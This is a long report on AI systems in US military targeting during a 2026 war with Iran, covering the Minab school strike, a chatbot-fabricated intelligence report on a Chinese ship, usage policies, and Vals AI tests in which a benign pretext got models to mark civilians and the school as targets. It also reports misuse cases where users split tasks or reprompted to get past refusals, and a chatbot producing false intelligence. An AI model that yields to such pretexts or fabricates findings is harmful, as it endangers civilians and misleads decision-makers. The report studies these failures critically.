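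In the later weeks, an average of roughly 340 targets a day, at an hour each, would have kept the same twenty people busy for 17 hours every day. The later list also included targets that nobody could have prepared in advance, such as launchers that had moved. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Wall Street Journal report from the first days, which warned that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

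Former commanders have also argued for using AI in this work. Retired Gen. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favors it in target selection because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people can. He told the military news site Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. His argument deserves weight because people can die when a report goes unread, as well as when it is misread.

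Claude's share of the target list is much less certain than the pace of the strikes. According to The Decoder, Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This figure is suspiciously close to the number of targets that US forces struck. Perhaps nearly every suggestion became a strike, or perhaps journalists retelling the story turned a count of the campaign's strikes into a count of the model's suggestions. "Suggested" could also mean anything from coming up with new targets to sorting a list that people had compiled over years.

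Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on X on March 11 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that advanced AI tools can reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds. He did not name Claude, any other assistant, or a particular target in the statement.

Emil Michael's statement that specialists develop target lists without AI is also hard to reconcile with the Arms Control Association's description of a system that generates them. Both accounts could be partly true if specialists maintain the master database of possible targets and Maven then selects and orders entries from it.

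### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so most of what follows comes from journalists who spoke to people familiar with it. The Decoder summarizes the Los Angeles Times' reporting, which traced the problem in the records, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the final stages.

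1. **An old classification.** US intelligence had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. It later became an elementary school, next to a site that the military still used.
2. **A note in the wrong system.** In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. No link connected the tool to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders.
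3. **Reviews without an update.** Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. According to the New York Times, the imagery behind the strike was seven years old.
4. **A recommendation.** Military records still labeled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day.
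5. **Incomplete checks.** Central Command reviewed its targets before the war. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.
6. **The strike.** Two cruise missiles hit the school on February 28, according to a UN fact-finding mission.

Seven-year-old imagery would date from about 2019, the year of the analyst's note, so it could have shown some of the same changes if it was taken after the conversion and someone had looked for them. More recent imagery would have made the check much easier.

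The failure centered on the MIDB, a database that dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the system's long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Old data had also turned up before Minab, in Syria in the mid-2010s, where some target records were 10 or 20 years old.

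US doctrine includes another safeguard, an optional process called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone started this process for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. If staff did vet the target, they must have failed to correct its old label.

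Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, blamed the command as well as its databases. He told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In his view, targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

#### Death tolls and the UN findings

Reports give different death tolls, partly because they count different things. The early figure comes from a UN panel that cited reports in the first week of the war (Al-Monitor, 2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count.

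| Count | All deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel of experts, March 2026 (Al-Monitor) | Not given | More than 160 |
| Minab's prosecutor (Shalev) | 156 | 120 |
| UN communication, July 2026 (EconoTimes) | At least 168 | Not given |
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | 157 | 123 |

The mission's figure of 157 deaths, including 123 children, is the best available. The March figure for children is higher than the mission's later total, so it may include adults by mistake. The July communication cited information the UN had received and did not present 168 as final. The prosecutor's count is close to the mission's, although the prosecutor's categories, as Shalev lists them, add up to 155.

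The mission's report, dated September 14, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the neighboring base had hit the school by accident, and considered the school building the target.

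Those who fired may still not have known it was a school, because an attacker who relies on an old record can aim at a building deliberately and be wrong about what it is. Reuters reports in *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) that the investigators criticized US forces for acting recklessly, which fits that reading. Press accounts quote the mission's legal conclusion in two forms, as an indiscriminate attack and as an attack directed at a civilian object. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

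The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev. But Cooper had acknowledged on May 19 that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the results until after the midterm elections. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

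#### What is known about AI's part

The evidence about Minab gets weaker at each step from the missile toward an assistant. Cooper's acknowledgment makes it almost certain that the missile was American. The outdated record is well supported, since the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and Bloomberg each reported part of the same failure. The account of Maven's recommendation comes from participants in the internal review who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They also said that some Central Command personnel had trusted the system's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists had taken minutes instead of the hours it once took.

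None of these accounts shows that Claude recommended the school. People usually infer this from two reported facts, that Claude was part of Maven and that Maven recommended the site. But Maven also contains computer vision and ordinary database software, and either could have put the school on a list. A simple filter for Revolutionary Guard facilities would have found it. Claude might have ranked the list, summarized the file, or had nothing to do with this target.

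It is also uncertain whether the strike would have differed without any AI. The wrong label came from people and an old database, and an analyst working by hand from the same record could have made the same choice. But a slower process might have produced a shorter first-day target list, which could have left out the school or given someone more time to look it up. The reports of misplaced confidence make this second possibility hard to dismiss.

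The other two questions have clearer answers. At least one person had seen the relevant facts, in 2019, but those who approved the strike apparently had not. There was also time to check, since the United States chose the day the war began. Checking this site would not have required secret intelligence. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. Votel's argument applies here too, because a search across all the databases might have found the crucial note, though a language model could have found it only if someone had first connected the systems.

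David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. Nothing in Bloomberg's account contradicts him, and Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack. Software could still have contributed indirectly, by influencing the person who decided.

### The false report on the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot. CNN revealed the episode on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

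The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) relays CNN's account of the error. The analyst asked a chatbot to analyze the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence from government holdings and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command.

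That second use may have done as much damage as the first. People are more likely to doubt a strange answer in a chat window than one in a report with the usual format, because they assume the usual work went into the report. Its readers would expect that somebody had compared the manifest with the intercepts.

The military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation and discovered the chatbot's part in it, according to the long extract of CNN's text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery. That appears to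 be a misreading, since in CNN's text such an analyst wrote the report.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is one person's judgment of how China might have reacted. Boarding a ship is not a strike, although putting armed troops on a foreign vessel can easily lead to a fight. CNN could not learn what the cargo was, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the ship's destination is also unknown. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented a component, misread a real entry in the manifest, or drew a bad conclusion from an intercept. Only the first would clearly be a hallucination, but all three would have looked the same in the finished report.

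The accounts do not name the chatbot. Since it had access to secret signals intelligence, it was probably a tool on a classified network and not the public version of ChatGPT or the unclassified portal GenAI.mil. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards. The episode is therefore weak evidence about any one product, but it shows that an approved, secure network does not protect against this kind of mistake, and that access to more secret data can make a wrong answer look better supported.

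The three questions have unusually clear answers here. Without the chatbot's conclusion, there would apparently have been no report and no interception plan. The people who planned the operation saw a finished report and did not at first know how the analyst had written it. Officials had enough time to check, and they called off the boarding after doing so. But they found the error at the last possible stage, after several earlier readers could have asked for the evidence.

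### Comparing the cases

The Chinese ship incident is the stronger case of an assistant's influence, although nobody died and no weapon was fired. CNN's sources described the task, the false answer, the report and the military's response, so a reader can trace how the advice led to the use of aircraft. But the account depends on anonymous sources. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon declined to comment, and Central Command did not immediately respond to questions.

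The harm at Minab is established, but the assistant's contribution to it is only alleged. No public document describes the steps between Claude's presence in Maven and the two missiles, so the evidence doesn't support citing Minab as a death caused by a chatbot. The outdated database doesn't clear AI of blame either, because Bloomberg's sources say that people trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

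Cooper has confirmed on the record that AI tools speed up the work in the Iran campaign as a whole. The evidence for Claude's role in choosing targets comes from press reports and descriptions of what the system can do. It seems likely that an assistant contributed indirectly to at least some of the 13,000 strikes, given how many tasks Maven's users could hand to it. No public evidence identifies which strikes.

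The evidence differs partly because of how the errors came to light. In the ship case, officials asked how a single report had been made, and its author could tell them. Tracing the error at Minab involves a platform with several kinds of software, a database with decades of entries, and an unpublished inquiry. The Pentagon could resolve much of the uncertainty by releasing the record of what Maven displayed for the school, which component produced the recommendation, and what the people who approved the target opened beforehand.

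## What public terms of service prohibit and whether assistants refuse

An officer who uses ChatGPT on her own phone to rank radar sites is subject to both her military service's rules and OpenAI's usage policy, which lists what people may not do with its models. Governments that buy access directly from AI companies often negotiate separate terms, so the public policies matter most for private accounts, ordinary business customers, and people abroad who sign up under false names.

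### How the policies changed

Some early policies excluded military work altogether. OpenAI's policy listed "military and warfare" among its banned uses until January 10, 2024, when the company published a new version without the phrase. The new version still prohibited users from harming people, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. An officer who planned fuel supplies with ChatGPT would have broken the old rule, at least on paper, but not the new one. The new version was less clear about an officer who ranked targets, because it did not specify whether choosing what a weapon hits counts as using the weapon.

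Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models also prohibited military uses. According to The Intercept (2024), Meta announced on November 4, 2024 that it was joining its rivals in defense work, and later that month marketing presented Llama as a convenient tool for planning airstrikes. The announcement covered US agencies and their contractors. The ban had been hard to enforce. For example, Meta could not stop the developers of ChatBIT, a Chinese tool based on Llama, by closing an account.

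Google's weapons pledge covered the company's own work, not what its customers did. In 2018, after employees protested against Google's part in Project Maven, the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both promises from its AI principles on February 4, 2025. In April 2026, Google signed a classified agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful government purpose", according to a news report that Fudan University relays.

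Anthropic made its weapons rules more detailed. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* quotes an older rule against using Claude to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute weapons". The 2025 version named specific categories, including high-yield explosives and nuclear weapons. *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, shows that the April 2026 text also prohibits developing "weaponization and delivery processes for the deployment of weapons".

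Another revision took effect on November 12, 2026. ConductAtlas reports that it adds provisions on weapons development and adds warnings to the penalties the company can impose. It also clarifies that the prohibitions do not exclude any industry or line of business as such.

Terms of service have generally moved from excluding military customers to prohibiting certain uses. This seems sensible, since most military paperwork is harmless, but it means the company has to work out what each request is for.

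### What the texts cover

Companies revise these texts often (ConductAtlas has captured five versions of Anthropic's policy), so the table dates each one. "Not named" means the policy has no specific rule on the subject, though a general ban on harm or illegal activity could still apply.

| Company and text | Weapons | Targeting | Surveillance | Military advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Bans developing, buying or using them | Not named | Bans some uses of biometrics, such as face databases built without consent | National security and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval |
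| Anthropic, September 2025 and April 2026 | Bans designing or producing them | Bans tracking a person's location without consent, including for battlefield management | Restricts tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring | Not named, but selected agencies can get exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis |
| Google, December 2024 | Not named | Not named | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Not named |
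| Meta (Llama 4), April 2025 | Bans illegal weapons and weapon development | Not named, but falls under the military ban | Bans espionage | Bans military uses, with exceptions for US agencies and contractors |
| xAI, January 2025 | Bans weapons of mass destruction | Not named | Bans violating people's privacy | Not named |

None of these policies mentions the officer's task of ranking sites for attack. Her private use of ChatGPT would probably break OpenAI's rule against national security work without the company's approval. Anthropic's location rule covers people, not radar sites, so whether she may use Claude would depend on how broadly the company interprets its weapons clause or the words "battlefield management".

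Anthropic's rules on surveillance are easier to apply. In its 2025 update, Anthropic said it still restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives the example of monitoring someone's movements without notice or consent. Under the exceptions for governments, as Anthropic described them in 2025, a selected agency could use the model to analyze foreign intelligence, but not to design or use weapons or conduct domestic surveillance.

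*Testing the Limits* (Dorsey, 2026) argues that the companies' "red lines" set a very low bar. It says that focusing on extreme cases, such as weapons without any human involvement, draws attention away from tools that help people select and prioritize targets. The table supports this criticism, since most of the policies name weapons but few mention targeting.

### Three ways to enforce a policy

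A company can train the model to refuse, run a classifier that blocks certain requests, or ban accounts.

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing, until it becomes likely to refuse similar requests. This behavior doesn't depend on human monitoring, and it remains when someone downloads the model. But the model responds to the wording of a request, so describing the same task differently can change its answer. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing.

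A classifier is a separate program that reads the request, the answer, or both, and estimates how likely they are to belong to a banned category. If the estimate is above a threshold, the platform blocks the exchange. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent users. A company can update a classifier without retraining the assistant, but the classifier protects only the platform it runs on.

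Account bans rely on evidence from many conversations. Investigators can notice that someone is asking for harmless pieces of code and assembling them into something dangerous. They usually find out after the person has received much of the help, and a banned user can open a new account.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, has examples of all three methods partly working.

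- **Refusals:** An Iranian actor who was building malware made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. It was less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for police control.
- **Classifiers:** Anthropic's filters for biology blocked a researcher's high-risk work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. The company judged that this substantially reduced the help the researcher received.
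- **Bans:** Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days. In Mali, a ban stopped a consultant from getting more design help for a surveillance system, but the system already ran on local models and stayed in use.

Anthropic caught these cases and says it picked them because they were notable, so they cannot show how often refusals or bans fail. They do show that the two methods make up for each other's weaknesses. A ban comes later than a refusal, which is immediate, but it can be based on months of behavior instead of a single conversation.

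### The Vals AI tests

In November 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested how well refusals and classifiers work when a model is asked to find targets (*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, 2026). It tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

In the first of three exercises, models marked targets in drone pictures of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The almost 200 camera views included soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. In the second, models reported whether people were visible in drone images, strikes followed the positive reports, and the models then saw pictures of the results. In the third, they marked and prioritized targets in real satellite images of Minab, where the school stood next to a military complex.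 These images dated from 2024 and 2025, before the strike.

About half of the models identified targets immediately, and almost all did so when the researchers repeated tasks with a harmless-sounding pretext, according to the summary in Terrill (2026), *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*. The "about half" figure depends on how often a model must comply to be counted, since Vals found that every model gave targets at least some of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each selected at least one target 71 percent of the time.

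The table gives results by model. The figures for marking any target come from *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026), and those for the school come from EconoTimes.

| Model | What it marked | Without the pretext | With the pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | At least one target | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least one target | 6% | 92% |
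| Claude Opus 5.5 | The Minab school | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The Minab school | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | The Minab school | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | The Minab school | 0% | 34% |

Each percentage for the school comes from 32 trials, so 69 and 72 percent differ by a single trial. The pretext therefore made no measurable difference to Opus 5.5, which usually marked the school with or without it. A result of zero in 32 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent.

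OpenAI's models may have scored zero because they declined the whole task, not because they recognized the school. When the pretext removed that reluctance, the same models marked the school in roughly a third of trials. Refusal training had probably hidden an error of judgment without correcting it. If a military customer asks for a version that refuses less, more of these mistakes could become visible, and more could reach a target file.

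Anthropic's models did worst in these scenarios, and no model did especially well, according to *ШІ моделі можна обманом змусити ідентифікувати цивільних осіб як військові цілі* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. The result is awkward for Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon was over limits on military use.

Seeing casualties did not reliably stop the models either. In one run of the second exercise, GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations, even though it was shown pictures of an aftermath after 20 of its reports. Most models continued, and those that stopped usually resumed when given the pretext.

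Vals encountered no classifier that blocked a request. Anthropic had announced two months earlier that it had launched new classifiers for weapons, but it described them as detecting work on high-yield explosives and weapons development, which does not include marking vehicles in a picture. In its reply to TechCrunch, Anthropic said its rules already ban the uses Vals tested and that it had more safeguards in development. OpenAI said it was working on training updates for its models that would cover drones and drone software.

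Most of the study's drone pictures were generated, and a model that recognizes an artificial image might treat the task as unreal even without a pretext. Vals did not measure accuracy in a deployed weapon, compliance with the law of armed conflict, or performance in US military workflows. It also did not ask the models to decide on a strike, which it says they typically refuse to do. The models marked images and no drone struck anyone, so Wilkins's headline is too strong.

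EconoTimes reports that Vals also considers general-purpose models impractical for live targeting because they are too slow and won't fit on a drone's onboard computer. The more immediate risk is that someone uses them to label large amounts of battlefield footage, which could then train a smaller, faster targeting system.

The tests suggest that a public assistant would rarely refuse the staff officer's request, because asking about radar sites in written reports is less alarming than asking for people to be marked in a picture. This is an inference, since Vals did not test her task.

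### The Iran-linked account

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case of targeting work on a public assistant. An actor with links to Iran used Claude to collect and analyze public data and develop recommendations for targeting US naval forces in the region. With Claude's help, the actor built software that gathered the data and tracked ships' positions, and the results went into what Anthropic calls "targeting handbooks".

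The material included:

- a list of US personnel whose names came from captions on public military photographs
- the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast by radio
- scripts for searching commercial satellite images
- a list of public websites that revealed naval movements
- research on known security flaws in equipment used aboard ships

Anthropic banned the account, built detections for similar activity, and shared information with government authorities. The account had also been used to design parts of a mass-surveillance platform for Iranian state systems. That work would have helped show who the customer was, because a hobbyist could also have a list of ship identifiers.

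Claude probably helped mainly by saving labor. Schuler (2026), in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, notes that much of the information was already public and that Claude helped automate its collection, analysis and packaging. A team of analysts could have done the same work without an assistant, but more slowly. The work falls mostly under target development, phase 2 of the targeting cycle.

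Nobody has shown that the handbooks affected an attack. Schuler notes that Anthropic did not identify the actor or say which ships, bases or areas were involved. IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether any specific Iranian operation used the material. Press coverage such as CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) drew on Anthropic's disclosure, so it does not independently confirm the attribution to Iran. Anthropic has an interest in appearing vigilant, but it is unlikely to have invented a story in which its product helped an adversary of the United States during a war.

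Anthropic's report on the naval work mentions no refusals. Each step could have passed as ordinary programming or research, and the company banned the account based on its activity as a whole. By then the actor had already compiled the handbooks and could keep them.

Another case in the same report is closer to the officer's question about air defenses. A China-based actor used Claude to build software that ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability. During the project, the actor changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic believes the actor is a defense researcher with links to Chinese military institutions.

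### Locating people from photos and text

An assistant's value to an attacker depends partly on how well it can find people. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports tests of this ability and separate simulations of weapons engineering. In one test, models estimated where each of 6,000 photos was taken. In another, they estimated where 1,697 users lived from a week of posts made in 2010.

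The median error is the distance that half of the guesses fall within. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were the strongest models on photos. Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model.

| Model or comparison | Photos: median error | Photos: within 1 km | Posts: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
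| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |
| Top human players, similar task | 151 km | Not given | Not tested |
| Always guessing New York City | Not tested | Not tested | 727 km |

The human figure comes from competitive players in the top 0.01 percent of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a street scene is. The players could move around in the scene, while the models had one fixed photo each, and the photos were more varied than street scenes. The comparison supports Anthropic's view that the best models are approaching superhuman skill at locating photos, but it does not measure how far they outperform people on the same pictures.

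An error of 37 km is far too large for a strike, but the best model placed almost a quarter of the photos within 1 km, which is close enough to start looking for a particular building. The user cannot tell whether a single answer is that accurate without other evidence, such as a second photo or a known workplace, which an intelligence service often has.

The posts revealed fewer exact locations. At least one model reliably placed 135 users, or 8 percent, within 1 km of their estimated home. Of these, 95 had mentioned a place such as a dormitory, venue or street. The models placed another 17 from indirect clues such as slang, local events and sports teams. Anthropic considers the remaining 23 mostly lucky guesses.

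The time models save may matter more than distance. In a third test, models used simulated social media content to link accounts that belonged to the same person. The median case contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes on average. Anthropic argues that the cost of analysts' time protects many people from this kind of attention more than secrecy does.

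Anthropic calls the synthetic social media data unrealistic in places, so the third test is better for comparing models than for predicting success against real people. The tests of posts and accounts mostly resemble searches for people in large cities. None of them required a model to locate a moving unit on a sparsely populated battlefield in near real time, and Anthropic leaves that to future research. But restrictions on web searches and on identifying users may have made the results for posts worse than a determined user could achieve.

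The table also shows roughly how much accuracy an attacker would lose if the best model refused to help. Switching from Mythos Preview to Kimi K3 makes the median error about ten times as large on photos, but on posts it increases the error only from about 20 km to 26 km. Refusing to locate people from photos therefore protects them more than refusing to locate them from posts, at least until open-weight models catch up.

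### The same question from three people

Suppose three people ask an assistant which public sources show where a navy's destroyers are in a strait, and how current each source is. The first is a staff officer on the ships' side who wants to know how much an enemy can see. The second is a journalist checking a government's claim that its ships have left, and the third is planning an attack on them.

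If an officer, an attacker and a journalist type the same words into a new chat with the same settings, the model receives the same tokens and computes the same probabilities for its answer. Refusal training therefore cannot make it answer the officer and refuse the attacker. Asking for a reason does not help much, because the attacker can claim to be a journalist. Telling them apart requires information from outside the text, such as a verified employer, the network they are using, or the account's recent activity.

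#### The case for refusing

A mistaken answer could contribute to deaths, which is far worse than the delay to an article that a mistaken refusal causes. The officer can also ask her own intelligence staff, and the journalist can call a shipping analyst, so a refusal hurts them less than it hurts an attacker who has no such help.

The Combating Terrorism Center, a research center at the US Military Academy, distinguishes between whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it will share that knowledge with someone who has terrorist intent. It expects that all frontier models will eventually have enough knowledge to meaningfully help terrorists, so protection will have to come from safeguards.

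Refusals can be useful even when users can get around them. Splitting a task into pieces to avoid a refusal takes time and some skill, and each new account gives investigators another chance to notice a pattern. A refusal could also help an officer by sending her to a system that her command has approved and that keeps a record.

#### The case for answering

Attackers are probably rare among the people who ask. Let *p* be the share of askers who are attackers, *H* the extra harm from answering one of them, and *B* the benefit of answering anyone else. Answering does more good than harm when

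(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*.

If 100 of every million askers are attackers, *p* is 0.0001, and refusing is better only if *H* is more than 9,999 times as large as *B*. *H* includes only the harm that the answer adds. The deaths of a destroyer's crew would be far worse than 10,000 delayed articles, but if the attacker could find the same ship-tracking websites with a search engine, the answer adds little harm.

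Assistants also refuse people who have good reasons to ask. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, argue that current models refuse many legitimate military questions when time is short and lives are at risk. Scale AI, which publishes a benchmark for safeguards, notes more generally that strengthening them can make models refuse harmless requests. Some of those requests could protect civilians. An officer may need to ask whether there is a school at a set of coordinates, as somebody needed to at Minab, but the wording is very similar to what an attacker would use.

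Usage restrictions may mostly hinder honest users. The Vals results suggest that a simple pretext gets around many refusals, while an officer or journalist who states the real purpose may still be refused. An attacker can also switch to an open-weight model, where the company has no account to ban.

#### Where to draw the line

Whether an assistant should answer depends on what the answer would add. Giving a general explanation of public ship trackers seems right, because the attacker, the officer and the journalist can all find it elsewhere, and the officer and the journalist have a legitimate use for it. The case for refusal is much stronger when someone asks for a list of named sailors with their ships, or asks the assistant to locate a private person's home from a photo. Such an answer would save the attacker significant work, and the officer and the journalist can usually do without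 it.

For questions in between, a company could answer and monitor the account. Suppose monitoring flags 95 of the 100 attackers in the example and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to an attacker. A flag therefore justifies human review, but not an automatic ban. In such a review, employees would read private conversations, which a journalist with confidential sources has good reason to fear.

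Anthropic's November 2026 policy includes a verification program for dual-use cybersecurity research, and a similar program could cover questions about military forces. Verification would help some users more than others. An officer could easily prove her employment, but a freelance reporter in a war zone might not be able to. A company would still have to monitor verified accounts because attackers can steal them.

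The officer could also use GenAI.mil, which is easier than proving her identity to a company. The platform's operator already knows that she works for the Pentagon, so the possibility that she is an enemy posing as an officer is a much weaker reason to refuse her. The assistant could still rank the radar sites incorrectly.

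## What government contracts allow

The contract the Pentagon negotiated with OpenAI, rather than OpenAI's public usage policy, governs an officer's use of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. A negotiated contract also governs the use of a language model inside Maven, although the AI company may have signed it with the platform's builder instead of the Pentagon. These contracts led to a public dispute in 2026 because the Pentagon wanted AI companies to set no limits of their own, while Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits.

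### The "any lawful use" clause

An "any lawful use" clause is a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the company. Officials and judges also write "all lawful uses". In a January 9, 2026, AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered his head of acquisition to put the clause into all of the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days, by July 8.

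Suppose a company's policy bans using its model to choose targets. A planner who asks the model which bridge to attack breaks the agreement, even if the attack would be legal, and the company could end the contract. Under an "any lawful use" clause, she breaks the agreement only if she breaks the law.

International humanitarian law regulates how people plan and carry out attacks, but it has no rule against asking a chatbot for advice. Relying on a chatbot's poor ranking of radar sites does not break the law unless it means that the attackers failed to take feasible precautions. Defense Department policies such as Directive 3000.09 can be stricter than the law, but a defense secretary can rewrite them without Congress.

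The clause also doesn't change the model, so an assistant trained to refuse certain requests will probably keep refusing them whatever the contract permits. Hegseth dealt with this separately by ruling out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers and ordering benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days.

In the same memorandum, Hegseth wrote that he wanted new models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release, and he ordered the removal of "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification. He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of his seven priority projects develops AI agents for "decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). He therefore asked for advice on targets while removing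 the companies' power to restrict it.

On June 5, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

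Trump's memorandum sets stricter testing requirements than Hegseth's. It requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" and calls for AI systems "optimized for their intended use". These requirements are hard to reconcile with a clause that permits every lawful use, since nobody can optimize or test an assistant for all of them. The Pentagon could satisfy both memoranda by keeping the broad clause in its contracts and giving staff a list of the uses it has tested.

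### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

xAI accepted the Pentagon's position fastest. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, it quickly agreed that Grok would have no restrictions. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe plans to use Grok on both classified and unclassified Pentagon networks. Google's classified agreement of April 2026 reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", which is almost the Pentagon's own wording.

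OpenAI announced a classified agreement on February 28, the day after Hegseth moved against Anthropic. OpenAI publicly named three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. Lawfare argues that the contract language OpenAI published is much weaker than this list. The limit on autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit on surveillance covers only "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information", so the contract might allow monitoring with a few constraints.

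If that reading is right, the Pentagon can loosen the limit on weapons without asking OpenAI. Hegseth could revise Directive 3000.09 so that a certain drone no longer needs human control. The contract would then stop barring OpenAI's models from that drone, unless it ties the limit to the directive as it stood at signing. Trump ordered an update to the directive in June, which gives Hegseth an opportunity to make such a change. Even the 2023 text does not always require a person to approve each attack.

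OpenAI's limit on high-stakes automated decisions comes closest to covering the officer's ranking of radar sites. But the limit would probably not apply, because a commander who reads her list and then approves a strike has made the decision, at least formally.
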